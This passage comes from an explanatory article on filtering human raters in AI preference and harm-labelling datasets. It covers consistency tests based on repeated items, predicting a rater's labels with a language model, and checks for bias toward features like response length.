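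The detailed results don't quite match the headline figure. Filtering out the less consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only that less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Even 11.3% is large, although most of the dataset consists of borderline prompts, whose labels change easily.

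A bigger difficulty is that this measure doesn't use repeated items. Prompts about the same type of harm can range from innocent questions to dangerous requests, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them will have more varied scores than one who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous. The measure may therefore treat case-by-case judgment as inconsistency.

That would help explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. Their filter may instead remove people with a more permissive but reasonable standard. The researchers have not tested whether the filter leads to better reward models.

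Their advice on collecting repeats is more useful for separating the two possibilities. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the two showings. For a rater who gives the same answer 82% of the time, as in the length example, 20 repeats give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This is precise enough to find raters who answer at random, but not to rank the rest.

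They also acknowledge that consistency tests miss raters who consistently interpret the question differently from others. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, and the remedy is to rewrite the question rather than remove either rater.

### Predicting a rater's labels from their other labels

Most datasets contain no repeats. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, test consistency without them by checking whether a language model can learn a rater's habits. They show the model ten comments that the rater has labelled as offensive or not, and ask it to predict the rater's other labels. They remove the rater if the predictions have an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) below 0.45.

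This method compares raters with themselves, so it can keep a consistent minority that a comparison with the majority would remove. It kept about 70% of the raters in one dataset and about 55% in another. Dutta and colleagues then used the remaining labels to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents find offensive. In the second dataset, the F1 scores were 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.44 to 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth, an older method based on agreement with other raters.

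The comparison is biased towards their method, though, because removing raters whose labels a language model predicts poorly should make the remaining labels easier for a language model to predict, whether or not they are better. The estimates for individual raters are also noisy, since a rater who labelled 20 comments has only ten available for the test.

A rater can be predictable and still biased, for example by marking every comment in a certain dialect as offensive. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency.

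### Known answers and irrelevant features

Items with checkable answers test whether a rater gets facts right, which consistency can't show. In the length example, the minority's 90% accuracy on the factual pairs shows that they read the responses carefully. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain their votes on length, but bias still could.

An analyst can look for bias by testing whether a rater's unusual choices follow a feature that should not matter. If two responses differ only in the name in the signature, a steady preference for one name can't come from a need for better information. Length is harder to test because extra text may be useful. An analyst could ask the minority to compare a brief answer with each of two longer versions, one that adds information and one that only adds repetition. Raters who prefer only the informative version to the brief answer want detail,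 while those who prefer both longer versions seem to be rewarding length itself.

Even this test depends on deciding that repetition has no value, and a language learner might disagree. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of how much a trained model should favour an attribute "a normative decision" that the labels do not determine. Almost everyone would call a preference for men's names a bias, but that agreement comes from shared values rather than from the likelihood.

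Even when raters do not share one true answer, some labels are better than others. If a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine, raters who prefer it are wrong about the dose, no matter how many of them there are. Kraus and Kroll argue against keeping all labels in subjective tasks, because people make careless mistakes in those tasks too.

They also warn against using detailed rules to force raters to agree. In one study they describe, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles defined television violence so precisely that raters agreed well. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

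Many comparisons involve both accuracy and style, since a response can be factually wrong and also pleasantly brief. If raters are asked about each separately, an analyst can use a model with one true answer for accuracy and a model with rater groups for style. The 20 raters who like detail could then help identify factual errors without the analyst counting their taste as a mistake.
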